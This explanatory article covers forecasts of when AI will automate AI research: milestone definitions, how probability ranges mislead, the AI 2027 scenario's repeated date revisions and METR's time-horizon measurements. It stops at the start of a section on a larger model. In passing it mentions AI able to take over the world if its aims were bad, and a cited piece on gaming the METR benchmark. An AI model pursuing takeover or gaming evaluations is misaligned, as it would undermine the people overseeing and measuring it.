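# Forecasts of when AI will automate AI research: how uncertain they are and how to explain them to the public

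## What is being forecast, and how a forecast states its doubt

The automation of AI research means AI systems doing the work of building better AI systems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, the share of approved code written by AI rose from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research work that AI finished on its own, with people supervising only at a high level, rose from 1% to 26%. Forecasters estimate when AI will do all the work of AI research, and how fast AI would improve from then on. Their estimates of the date differ by decades, and a single forecaster's range often spans decades too.

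### What the work consists of

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn mathematics faster if its practice problems came in a different order. She must first decide whether to test this idea before the twenty others on her list. Then somebody writes the software that reorders the problems, trains one small model on each ordering and scores the results. The training takes hours or weeks on expensive chips that every other experiment in the company also needs. She then has to judge whether a small gain is real, whether it would hold in a far larger model, and what to try next. A change that passes is used in the next big training run, which can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues.

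Forecasters usually split the human part of AI research into coding and "research taste". Coding is everything needed to turn a chosen idea into a running experiment. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group best known for its AI 2027 scenario, describes taste in *AI Futures Model* (2025) as the skill of setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them.

Progress in coding is easy to see. The best score on SWE-Bench, a test that uses real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub, rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% by May 2026, according to *Automating AI Research* (2026) by Jack Clark of Anthropic. Research taste matters too, because a company whose AI writes all its code may still need people to decide what code is worth writing. Taste is harder to test, and the evidence is patchier. Chan and colleagues point to settings in which AI predicts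 better than experts which research ideas will succeed, but also to GPT-6's failure on some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

### Three questions under one name

"When will AI automate AI research?" can mean when AI will do all the coding, or when it will do all the research, including choosing the ideas. The person asking may instead want to know how much faster AI will improve once that happens. The answers could fall years apart, and people switch between these questions without noticing. Anthropic reports that over 80% of its code came from AI by May, but that in August AI was doing only 26% of the research work without close supervision. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but the first doesn't mean that research is 80% automated.

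The pace of progress causes the most confusion, because two different speeds have similar names. Uplift is how many times faster people work with AI than without it, and acceleration is how many times faster the AI systems themselves improve. Suppose a project takes three weeks of coding and three weeks of waiting for experiments. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the coders get a tenfold uplift, but the project still takes 3.3 weeks instead of six, so it goes only 1.8 times as fast. This is why Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, insist that 1.7 times faster progress is a much bigger deal than 1.7 times more productive employees. Anthropic has set itself a warning line based on progress, which Luisa Rodriguez (2026), in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains is crossed when AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress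 into one.

Forecasters say "timelines" when they mean the date of a milestone and "takeoff" when they mean the speed of progress after it. Some methods can address only timelines. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, limits its predictions to timelines because its model doesn't treat coding and research taste as separate skills.

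Journalism also mixes different kinds of forecast. Mother Jones's *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes three prominent people worried about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, expected an intelligence explosion in 2027. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, saw a "reasonable chance" of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of the government within six months. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some evidence, taken naively, implied extreme superintelligence within a year. These forecasts concern a pace of progress, a catastrophe and a level of ability, each with its own degree of confidence, but a reader could easily take them for three estimates of the same date.

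### The milestones, in order

The best-known forecasts define their milestones by what a company would choose. An Automated Coder exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The choice is hypothetical, so nobody has to lose a job for the milestone to be met. This kind of definition avoids a problem with percentages. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) notes that a forecast of AI replacing 99% of remote jobs depends on how hard the final 1% is to automate, which may not matter much for anything else. The AI Futures Project needed a more exact definition for its model, in which an Automated Coder using 5% of a company's computing power would get as much coding done as the company's entire staff working without AI.

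The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which arrives when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In the project's technical version, such a system must match the research taste of the top human researcher and also qualify as an Automated Coder, so it can't come before one. The wait between the two could be short or long, depending on how good AI's research taste is when the Automated Coder arrives, how quickly that taste improves, and how much a shortage of chips for experiments slows progress.

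Top-Expert-Dominating AI can automate all white-collar work. The model's working test is whether AI can automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States after three months of preparation with a large technology company's resources. Since white-collar work includes AI research, this milestone should come last, but forecasters disagree about how long after the Superhuman AI Researcher it will arrive. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, expects the step to be quick because automated researchers would work on building better AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that forecasters with long timelines usually reject this reasoning. They think progress would be limited by things outside AI research, such as collecting data in other fields, so they learn little from evidence that AI speeds up AI research about when it will beat experts at everything else.

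Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The definition depends on the pace of progress, not on the arrival of a particular system, so an explosion could begin before AI research is fully automated, and full automation could also happen without an explosion following.

Milestones with similar names can have quite different requirements. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) forecast a "superhuman coder", which sounds like an Automated Coder but is a good deal harder to achieve. It requires a company to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each doing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the best engineer, on 5% of the company's computing power. Comparing a date for one milestone with a date for the other can make it look as if forecasters changed their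 minds when they may not have.

### One forecast, several true summaries

A careful forecaster spreads 100% of probability over all the dates on which the event could happen, rather than giving a single date. Here is an invented forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher, from January 2026.

| Year | Chance it arrives then | Chance it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 18% | 23% |
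| 2028 | 14% | 37% |
| 2029 | 10% | 47% |
| 2030 | 8% | 55% |
| 2031–2050 | 35% | 90% |
| After 2050, or never | 10% | 100% |

The most likely single year is 2027, which statisticians call the mode. The median is the date with even odds of the event coming before or after it. Here the cumulative probability passes 50% in the spring of 2030, so "most likely 2027" and "even odds by 2030" both describe the same forecast. There is also an 82% chance that 2027 is the wrong year, and a 77% chance that the milestone will still lie ahead when 2027 ends. The numbers in this example are invented, but real forecasts can have the same shape. Ord describes a forecast by Kokotajlo, for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, that peaked in 2028 with only a 27% chance of arrival by then and had its median in 2030. Reporters who compare the mode of an old forecast with the median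 of a new one can find a delay of years even if the forecast has not changed. The AI Futures Project complains in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that several newspapers made this comparison.

A range means very little without a stated probability. In the table, the years 2027 to 2030 hold exactly half the probability. The usual 80% range, which leaves out the earliest tenth and the latest tenth, runs from about April 2027 to the end of 2050. Both ranges accurately describe the same forecast, but the second is roughly six times as wide.

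Nearly all of the forecast's range falls after its median date. An event that hasn't happened can't arrive before today, but trouble with chips, energy or investment could delay it for decades, which gives the forecast a long right tail. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. He has since changed his dates a lot, but this lopsided shape is typical.

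Forecasters also prefer medians to averages because of the tail. Suppose the 35% in the table has an average date of 2038 and the last tenth has an average date of 2075. The average for the whole forecast is then about 2036. If the forecaster changes the average date for the last tenth to 2125, the overall average jumps to 2041, although her forecast for the next twenty-four years is unchanged. The median stays in the spring of 2030.

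A forecast's median can move later just because time passes without the event. If AI research is not automated in 2026 or 2027, the forecaster removes the 23% she had put on those years and scales up the remaining probabilities to total 100%. The most likely year is now 2028, at 18%, and the median moves into the first half of the 2030s, although she has learned only that automation hasn't happened yet.

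Many prominent forecasts are conditional, meaning they hold only if a stated assumption does. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no slowdown by governments or companies, and no serious break in supply chains. If the invented forecast carries the same condition, a reader who sees a 40% chance of a slowdown that would rule out 2027 can multiply 18% by 0.6 to get about an 11% chance for 2027. Even forecasters can lose track of the condition. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) admitted that the team had not been clear about whether its dates allowed for a deliberate slowdown. The team's documents implied that they did, while some members had assumed that they did not. Since that update, the dates have been for a world where AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

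Conditional forecasts can also show which evidence would change forecasters' estimates. METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked experts and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts) how likely a three-fold acceleration was. When they were asked to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended month-long projects, the experts' median rose to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%. Success on day-long tasks would have changed their estimates little, because many already expected it by 2027.

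### Doubt within a forecaster, disagreement between forecasters

Everything in the table is one person's doubt. Disagreement between people is something else, and an average can hide either of them.

An average of several forecasts doesn't show how much the forecasters disagree or how unsure each of them is. If one forecaster expects the milestone in 2028 and another in 2044, each give or take a year, their average is 2036, a date neither considers remotely likely. If two others both expect 2036, give or take eight years, their average is also 2036, and anyone who looks only at how closely they agree will wrongly think the date is almost settled.

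Pooling the forecasts in each pair gives nearly the same result. The variance of a pool (the square of the give-or-take figure) is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the central dates. That is 1 + 64 for the confident pair and 64 + 0 for the doubtful pair, so both pools come out at 2036, give or take about eight years. But it is worth finding out who is wrong in the confident pair, because that would remove nearly all the doubt, while the doubtful pair have no disagreement to resolve.

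Central banks would like to gauge uncertainty from how far the forecasters in a survey differ, so economists have studied whether this works. In *Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement*, Lahiri and Sheng showed that total uncertainty is the disagreement among forecasters plus the variability they expect from future shocks common to them all. Disagreement is a fair stand-in for uncertainty only when the environment is stable, and its reliability also depends on how far ahead people are forecasting. In *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement*, Rich and Tracy (2018) found that the two hardly moved together in forecasts of euro area growth, inflation and unemployment. Applying these findings to AI is an analogy, since inflation gets a new official figure every month and the automation of AI research will happen once, if at all. But for a one-off event years away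 in a fast-changing industry, agreement among forecasters is weak evidence that they know the answer.

In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic published three forecasts of when a superhuman coder would arrive. The medians were 2028, 2030 and 2033, and the respective 80% ranges were 2026 to 2040, 2026 to after 2050, and 2027 to after 2050. The medians differed by up to five years, but the uncertainty within each forecast was larger, with even the narrowest range spanning fourteen years.

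Ord thinks disagreement among forecasters should make each of them less certain. A forecaster who gives a narrow range despite the disagreement has to believe that equally well-informed people are seeing things less clearly than she is, and she can't expect to be right about that every time. This is a good argument for wide ranges, but agreement is a weaker reason for confidence, because forecasters read and talk to each other and their forecasts aren't independent. For example, the AI Futures Project reported that in August 2026 Kokotajlo lengthened one of the inputs to his own forecast partly in deference to two colleagues.

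As of December 2026, serious forecasts range from 2027 to around the middle of the century, partly because they are for different milestones. Lifland and colleagues think a Superhuman AI Researcher is likely in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. The METR model of February 2026 gives a date of about 2032 for the automation of 99% of AI research. Ord's median is 2038 for AI powerful enough to take over the world if its aims were bad. He also cites a late forecast of 2045 from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, for the full automation of remote work. Forecasts for the same milestone would differ less, but they would still differ. Mowshowitz, for example, read the same November evidence as Lifland and colleagues and put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

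## The AI 2027 scenario and its revisions

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI agents improve gradually until, in 2027, they code well enough to speed up AI research itself. In the scenario, AI passes human level around the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. It has two endings, one in which the race between companies and countries continues and one with a slowdown.

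The team has since revised its dates every few months, moving them later through 2025 and earlier through 2026. By November 2026 the dates were back in 2027. Because the team gave reasons each time, readers can estimate how much of each change came from events and how much from rethinking the method.

### Why the authors chose 2027

Kokotajlo's median for AGI (artificial general intelligence) was 2027 when the team started its first draft in January 2024, and had moved to 2028 by publication. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped with the writing, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely year, and "because it would be annoying to change". The other members' medians were in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that events would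 go more slowly in about four cases out of five.

A scenario also needs definite dates, whereas a forecast can give a range. Lifland said on the interview podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the team saw a lack of good scenarios that played events all the way through. The writer of such a scenario has to pick a date for automated coding, not a range such as 2026 to 2050.

Using the most likely year is reasonable for a single event but works less well for a chain of events. The AI 2027 team wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. Suppose a story has five steps in a row, each of which will most likely take four months but has even odds of taking more than six. A writer who gives every step its most likely length finishes in 20 months. If the steps are independent and their lengths follow a lognormal distribution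 (a curve with a long tail of slow outcomes), the most likely total is about 32 months. Some step usually runs late, so a story in which none does will be too fast, even if each step looks sensible.

AI 2027 introduced its scenario as a "best guess" about what superhuman AI might look like. The AI Futures Project said at the time that it was uncertain, and it published ranges in a supplement. But it didn't add a note to the opening page until 22 November 2025. The note said that 2027 had been its most likely year and that its medians were somewhat later. In January 2026, the project conceded that it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently.

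### Who held which date in April 2025

The supplement gives three median forecasts for when a superhuman coder will arrive. Nikola Jurkovic, who isn't one of the scenario's five authors, gave 2028, Lifland gave 2030, and three professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch gave a combined forecast of 2033. Kokotajlo also gave 2028, but for a quite different milestone. His forecast was for AGI, by which the team means Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

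The forecasters disagreed mainly about how much AI would still lack once it matched the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of realistic, automatically scored AI research tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic listed the remaining gaps and asked each forecaster how many months it would take to close them at the 2024 pace of progress. For learning to work without ready-made tests and detailed instructions, Jurkovic's median was 3 months, Lifland's was 6 and FutureSearch's was 18.3. For handling large, complex codebases, the medians were 3, 3 and 11 months. The forecasters also allowed time for gaps nobody had thought of, for which FutureSearch's median was nearly 15 months and Jurkovic's was 3.

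None of these figures came from a measured trend in the skill itself; at best, they relied on loose proxies. The team later added a disclaimer that the forecast rested substantially on intuitive judgment. FutureSearch had published its disagreement the day the scenario came out, in Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025), *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*.

### The dates, side by side

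The ranges below are 80% ranges.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Median | Range | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Jurkovic | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 | First forecast |
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 | First forecast |
| April 2025 | FutureSearch | Superhuman coder | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 | First forecast |
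| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 2028 | – | Lifland and Jurkovic's argument about gaps |
| July 2025 | Lifland | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 2033, from 2031 | – | Corrected model; signs that AI tools could slow programmers down |
| November 2025 | Kokotajlo | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 2030 | – | Progress slower than in the scenario |
| December 2025 | Lifland | Automated Coder | mid-2032 | mid-2027 to 2085 | New model and new milestone |
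| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | December 2030 | – | New model |
| January 2026 | Lifland | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | January 2035 | – | New model |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | mid-2028, from late 2029 | – | Faster trend; lower bar for the milestone |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | mid-2030, from early 2032 | – | Faster trend |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 | Two extra methods |
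| August 2026 | Halstead | Automated Coder | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 | First forecast |
| August 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 | Two extra methods |
| November 2026 | Whole team | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely in 2027 | – | METR's report on Anthropic |
| November 2026 | Whole team | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 | – | METR's report on Anthropic |

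The milestone column changes twice, so the table can understate a shift in either direction. Lifland's median forecast in April 2025 was 2030 for a superhuman coder, and in August 2026 it was January 2030 for an Automated Coder. The dates are similar, but an Automated Coder is the easier milestone, so his date for the same achievement had moved later. In November 2026 the milestone changed from Automated Coder to Superhuman AI Researcher, which is harder, so the team brought its dates forward by more than the table suggests.

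### 2025: mostly changes of method

In May 2025, a month after publication, Lifland corrected both of his models in response to feedback, not to any new AI system. The median forecast moved from 2027 to 2029 in one model and from 2028 to 2030 in the other.

The team also found an error in its model, in which AI speeds up research slightly at first and much more by the time a superhuman coder exists, with steady growth in between. If the multiplier starts at 1.1 and ends at 8.5, the code should have grown only the part above 1, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a multiplier of 1.87 at the halfway point. Instead, it grew the whole multiplier, which gives 3.06. The model therefore greatly overstated the speed-up along the way, which made the median forecast for a superhuman coder about nine months too early.

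Events had more influence on Kokotajlo's revisions in 2025. In February he gave Lifland and Jurkovic's gaps argument as his main reason for moving his forecast from 2027 to 2028, but thought a slowdown in the gains from training ever-larger models had also shifted his intuitions. In August he moved it to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. By November his forecast was "around 2030", because progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario.

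Then in December the team replaced its model. The AI Futures Project reported that the new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one, in large part because the team now assumed that AI would help less before coding was fully automated. The team had also switched to an easier milestone, Automated Coder, but that change by itself would have made the forecast date earlier.

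Lifland adjusted the new model's dates using his own judgment. By January 2026 his median for an Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than the model's. His median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI was a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model left out the automation of chip research and of the wider economy, both of which he expected to speed up progress. These adjustments were about as large as some of the headline revisions.

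### 2026: faster progress, and a lower bar

In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecast dates about a year and a half earlier, for four reasons. METR had released a new version of its time horizon measurements, which track the length of task AI can complete. The team had added results for three new models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo and Lifland had concluded that time horizons were doubling faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo had also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one year, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

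The new models' results are new evidence, and the lower requirement is a change of judgment that one of those models prompted. The faster doubling time rests partly on new results and partly on further analysis of old ones. A simple extrapolation gives a rough idea of how much time the lower requirement and the faster doubling time each save. Cutting the requirement to a third removes about 1.6 doublings, which saves about six months at Kokotajlo's new rate of four months per doubling. His old rate was 5.5 months, so if ten doublings remained, the faster rate would save another 15 months. The real model is more complicated, but on these figures the faster doubling time mattered more than the lower requirement.

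The team had other reasons to move in the same direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would mean an Automated Coder arriving in 2028. The team also gave a little weight to researchers inside AI companies who expected automation even sooner and had stuck to that view.

In August, both men changed their forecasts by a smaller amount, about half a year. The AI Futures Project had added two ways to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive, one based on coding uplift and the other on AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave similar dates, and became slightly more confident. The methods are less independent than this suggests, because they all feed the same model and the same people chose the inputs. The AI Futures Project admitted that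 its members might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the results of a simplified uplift model before choosing his inputs.

In August the team decided that its dates would not account for deliberate slowdowns. This would also make the dates earlier for any member who had been allowing for a slowdown, even without new evidence about AI.

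Lifland and Halstead both moved the model's August dates later to allow for errors they had not thought of. Lifland had done the same in 2025, choosing 2030 for a superhuman coder when his model gave December 2028, and he now thought the later date looked more accurate. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident, and cut it to 60%. But unknown errors can also make a model's forecast too late, and within three months the team had found one that did.

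### November 2026: a surprise the model had nearly ruled out

On 10 November Lifland and colleagues announced that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if there was no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of one before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. The group also gave a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. That is a range of probabilities, while the other ranges in the table are dates.

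The team's biggest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. The team took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7 times, five months earlier than in the original scenario. In August, the chance of such a speedup by November had been less than 4% even under Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three.

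The new evidence that prompted November's revision also undermined the method. The team tried several simpler extrapolations. One extended the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line, which gave July or September 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher, depending on how it treated uncertainty in the inputs. Another extended the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff reported in their own work and gave mid-2028. A third extended Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI was doing and gave late 2027. None of the three allowed for AI speeding up its own improvement any further.

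The team also kept the old model and discarded every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate. The median date in the rest was February 2027. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates moved later, because this implied that progress had been accelerating less steeply. This filtering is a sensible way to use new evidence if the model is basically right, but if it isn't, the remaining futures may match the present by accident and go wrong afterwards. The team looked for the cause of its mistake but reached no strong conclusions, and published quickly because it thought the news was urgent.

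The forecast assumes no slowdown, and that condition matters more now than it did in 2025 because the forecasters are trying to bring a slowdown about. They have called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan on 30 November for pacing AI development, the team's response, Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called it a step in the right direction and repeated that the best course was to pause as soon as possible. If they succeed and 2027 passes without a Superhuman AI Researcher, that won't show the forecast was wrong.

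### What dates that move this much are worth

The team's longer record is a strong reason to distrust its dates, which can move so far in ten months that they seem a poor basis for any plan. Lifland's median for AGI was 2060 in 2021, 2050 in mid-2022, 2038 at the start of 2024, 2031 in April 2025 and 2035 by November 2025. Kokotajlo's went from about 2070 in 2018 to 2030 by the end of 2020, then to 2027 and back to the end of 2030. In January 2026 Lifland thought AGI was as likely to arrive after January 2035 as before it. That November his team gave it at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028.

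Some inputs were so uncertain that large swings in the forecast were almost inevitable. In April 2025, Lifland estimated how long a task, measured in human working time, an AI would need to complete on METR's tests to count as a superhuman coder. His median was ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Even with good inputs, dates based on exponential growth can shift dramatically with small changes in the rate of acceleration, as Mowshowitz points out in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

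Critics of the November revision have also questioned whether the team is following the right evidence. Tadepalli, who had largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, decided within weeks that people were updating too quickly. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than the scenario and similar forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing.

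The team replies that a forecaster should revise in either direction as the evidence changes, and it subtitled the April update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" The principle is sound, because a forecaster who expects her next revision to make an event look more likely should have raised the probability already. Her revisions should therefore be hard to predict, and if her forecast never moved, she either learned nothing or ignored what she learned.

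The record only partly meets this standard, because the revisions go both ways but come in streaks. Lifland's AGI median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. Kokotajlo's moved later four times in a row between February 2025 and January 2026. Since then, both men have moved their dates only earlier. Forecasters would produce streaks like these if they moved only part of the way each time the evidence changed. Mowshowitz makes this complaint about the November revisions, and he thinks people should have made many of them months earlier. There are too few revisions to prove that forecasters adjust too slowly, and the revisions aren't independent of each other.

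Between December 2025 and August 2026, Lifland's median for an Automated Coder moved forward by more than two years, but the date by which he gave it a 10% chance stayed at about June 2027. Someone deciding whether to prepare for automated coding by mid-2027 would therefore have faced about the same odds both times.

Unlike the other revisions, November's raised the probability for 2027 itself. Lifland's August probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 can't have been higher than his probability of an Automated Coder by then, since the Automated Coder has to come first. Suppose it was 15%, and that "likely" now means 60%. The odds have then risen from about 0.18 to 1.5, which is justified only if the new evidence is eight or nine times as likely if the milestone arrives in 2027 as if it doesn't. METR would not be surprised if the true pace at Anthropic were anywhere from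 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. A reader who also starts from 15% but thinks the evidence is only three times as likely if the milestone arrives in 2027 should end up at about 35%.

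## Two models that turn assumptions into dates

The AI Futures Project gets its dates from a computer model with 33 parameters, numbers that somebody has to measure or guess. Its members run the model many times with different values, then adjust the results by judgement. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, studied the model, found it very complex and wrote one with eight parameters in about 15 hours. METR published Kwa's model in February 2026. Its median forecast for the automation of 99% of AI research is 2032.

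Both models contain the same feedback loop. More computing power and better software make AI more capable, more capable AI does a larger share of the research, and the extra research improves the software. The hard part is estimating how capable AI must be to do all of the research. The AI Futures Project originally used METR's time horizon to estimate this. Kwa was a lead author of the paper that introduced the time horizon, but he left it out of his model because he suspects it is too poorly defined for this purpose.

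### What a time horizon measures

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed rating AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the time people typically need for them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page with the current estimates, explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. An AI system then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

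chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, meaning the length at which the AI succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the AI succeeds 80% of the time, which equals h × (1/4)^(1/β). In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at about 1 hour 10 minutes.

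A 12-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task in human time, not how long the AI works alone. AI usually finishes several times faster than a person would. The AI's chance of success can also be well above or below 50% on a particular 12-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

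### Where the measure runs out

The estimates are imprecise because METR has few long tasks. It first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a January note for METR (2026), Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. That month METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take eight hours or longer, to 31. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, so the other lengths are estimates. No task is longer than 30 hours, and since May METR has warned that any horizon above 16 hours is unreliable.

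The original set also had few medium-length tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that most of the progress in 2025 was at horizons between one and four hours, where the set had only 14 tasks.

With so little data, the choice of formula matters. Barry tried reasonable alternatives to METR's curve, which lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. He also changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This could only improve its results, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and a flatter curve takes longer to drop to 50%. When Barry removed the tasks that METR had made public, the 50% horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of Opus 4.6's high scores on five of them. METR still considers the choice of tasks a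 bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of formula.

The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions, automatic scoring and no need to know a particular company's code. An informal update in METR's *Notes* reports that, on a different coding test, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic scoring. Horizons are similar for mathematics, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks done by looking at a computer screen and operating the computer.

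The worst difficulty for forecasting is with long time horizons. Kwa asks what a three-year horizon would mean. It could mean that an AI can do a three-year project with the feedback a manager normally gives, or that it can do the whole project with no help. METR has no tasks in which the AI works with a person over several rounds, so its data can't show which meaning is right, and the two could imply very different dates.

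### From a horizon to a date

The simplest forecast counts the doublings between the latest horizon and one assumed to be long enough to automate coding. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* gives METR's 80% horizon for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, from February or March 2026, as 3 hours 6 minutes. If the target is a working year, or about 2,000 hours, the horizon has to grow about 645-fold, which takes about 9.3 doublings.

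| Horizon needed | Doublings | Months, if each takes 4 | Months, if each takes 7 | Months, if the first takes 4 and each later one 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working year | 9.3 | 37 | 65 | 25 |
| 3 working years | 10.9 | 44 | 76 | 27 |
| 125 working years | 16.3 | 65 | 114 | 33 |

If the required time horizon is one to three years and the doubling time stays constant, reaching it takes from about three years to over six, which means a date between spring 2029 and summer 2032, before adding any other assumptions. The starting point matters less. Anthropic released a stronger version of Mythos Preview in April, and the same post predicts an 80% horizon of 4.6 hours for it. Starting there would move the date about two months earlier at the faster doubling rate and four months earlier at the slower one.

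The data support both rates. METR found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about these figures, argues that the recent pace is probably temporary. AI companies had begun to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and they could increase that spending very fast only because it started so low. A reader replied that the 80% horizons had already returned to their earlier slope, although the 50% horizons had not. METR later estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. This is evidence against a general slowdown, but it is an estimate of overall progress rather than horizons.

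The right-hand column represents the assumption that matters most, that doublings get faster. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, it will always be finite, so there will always be some task long enough that a company should hire a person instead. But most forecasters expect AI to beat people eventually at tasks of any length. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) argues that the horizon must then become infinite at some date, which is impossible at a steady doubling rate. In the right-hand column, the total can never exceed 40 months, however long the required horizon.

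This explains how the team's members could disagree so much about the requirement. Kokotajlo originally set it at three years and Lifland at about 125 years. If each doubling is 10% faster than the last, the gap between their figures shifts the forecast date by less than six months. The shift is 21 months if every doubling takes four months, and more than three years if every doubling takes seven.

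The AI Futures Model has a parameter for this, the "doubling difficulty growth factor". At 1, every doubling is as hard as the one before, and below 1 each is easier than the one before. Kwa found that changing this one parameter could move the date of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In the comments on the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* post, a member of the team set it to 0.99, which makes each doubling only very slightly easier, and the model's date moved to January 2040. Past time horizons provide very little evidence about the right value, because a trend that is just starting to bend looks almost straight.

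### The larger model in three stages

The AI Futures Model tracks effective compute, which is the computing power a company uses for training multiplied by how efficiently its software uses that power. If both double, effective compute rises fourfold.

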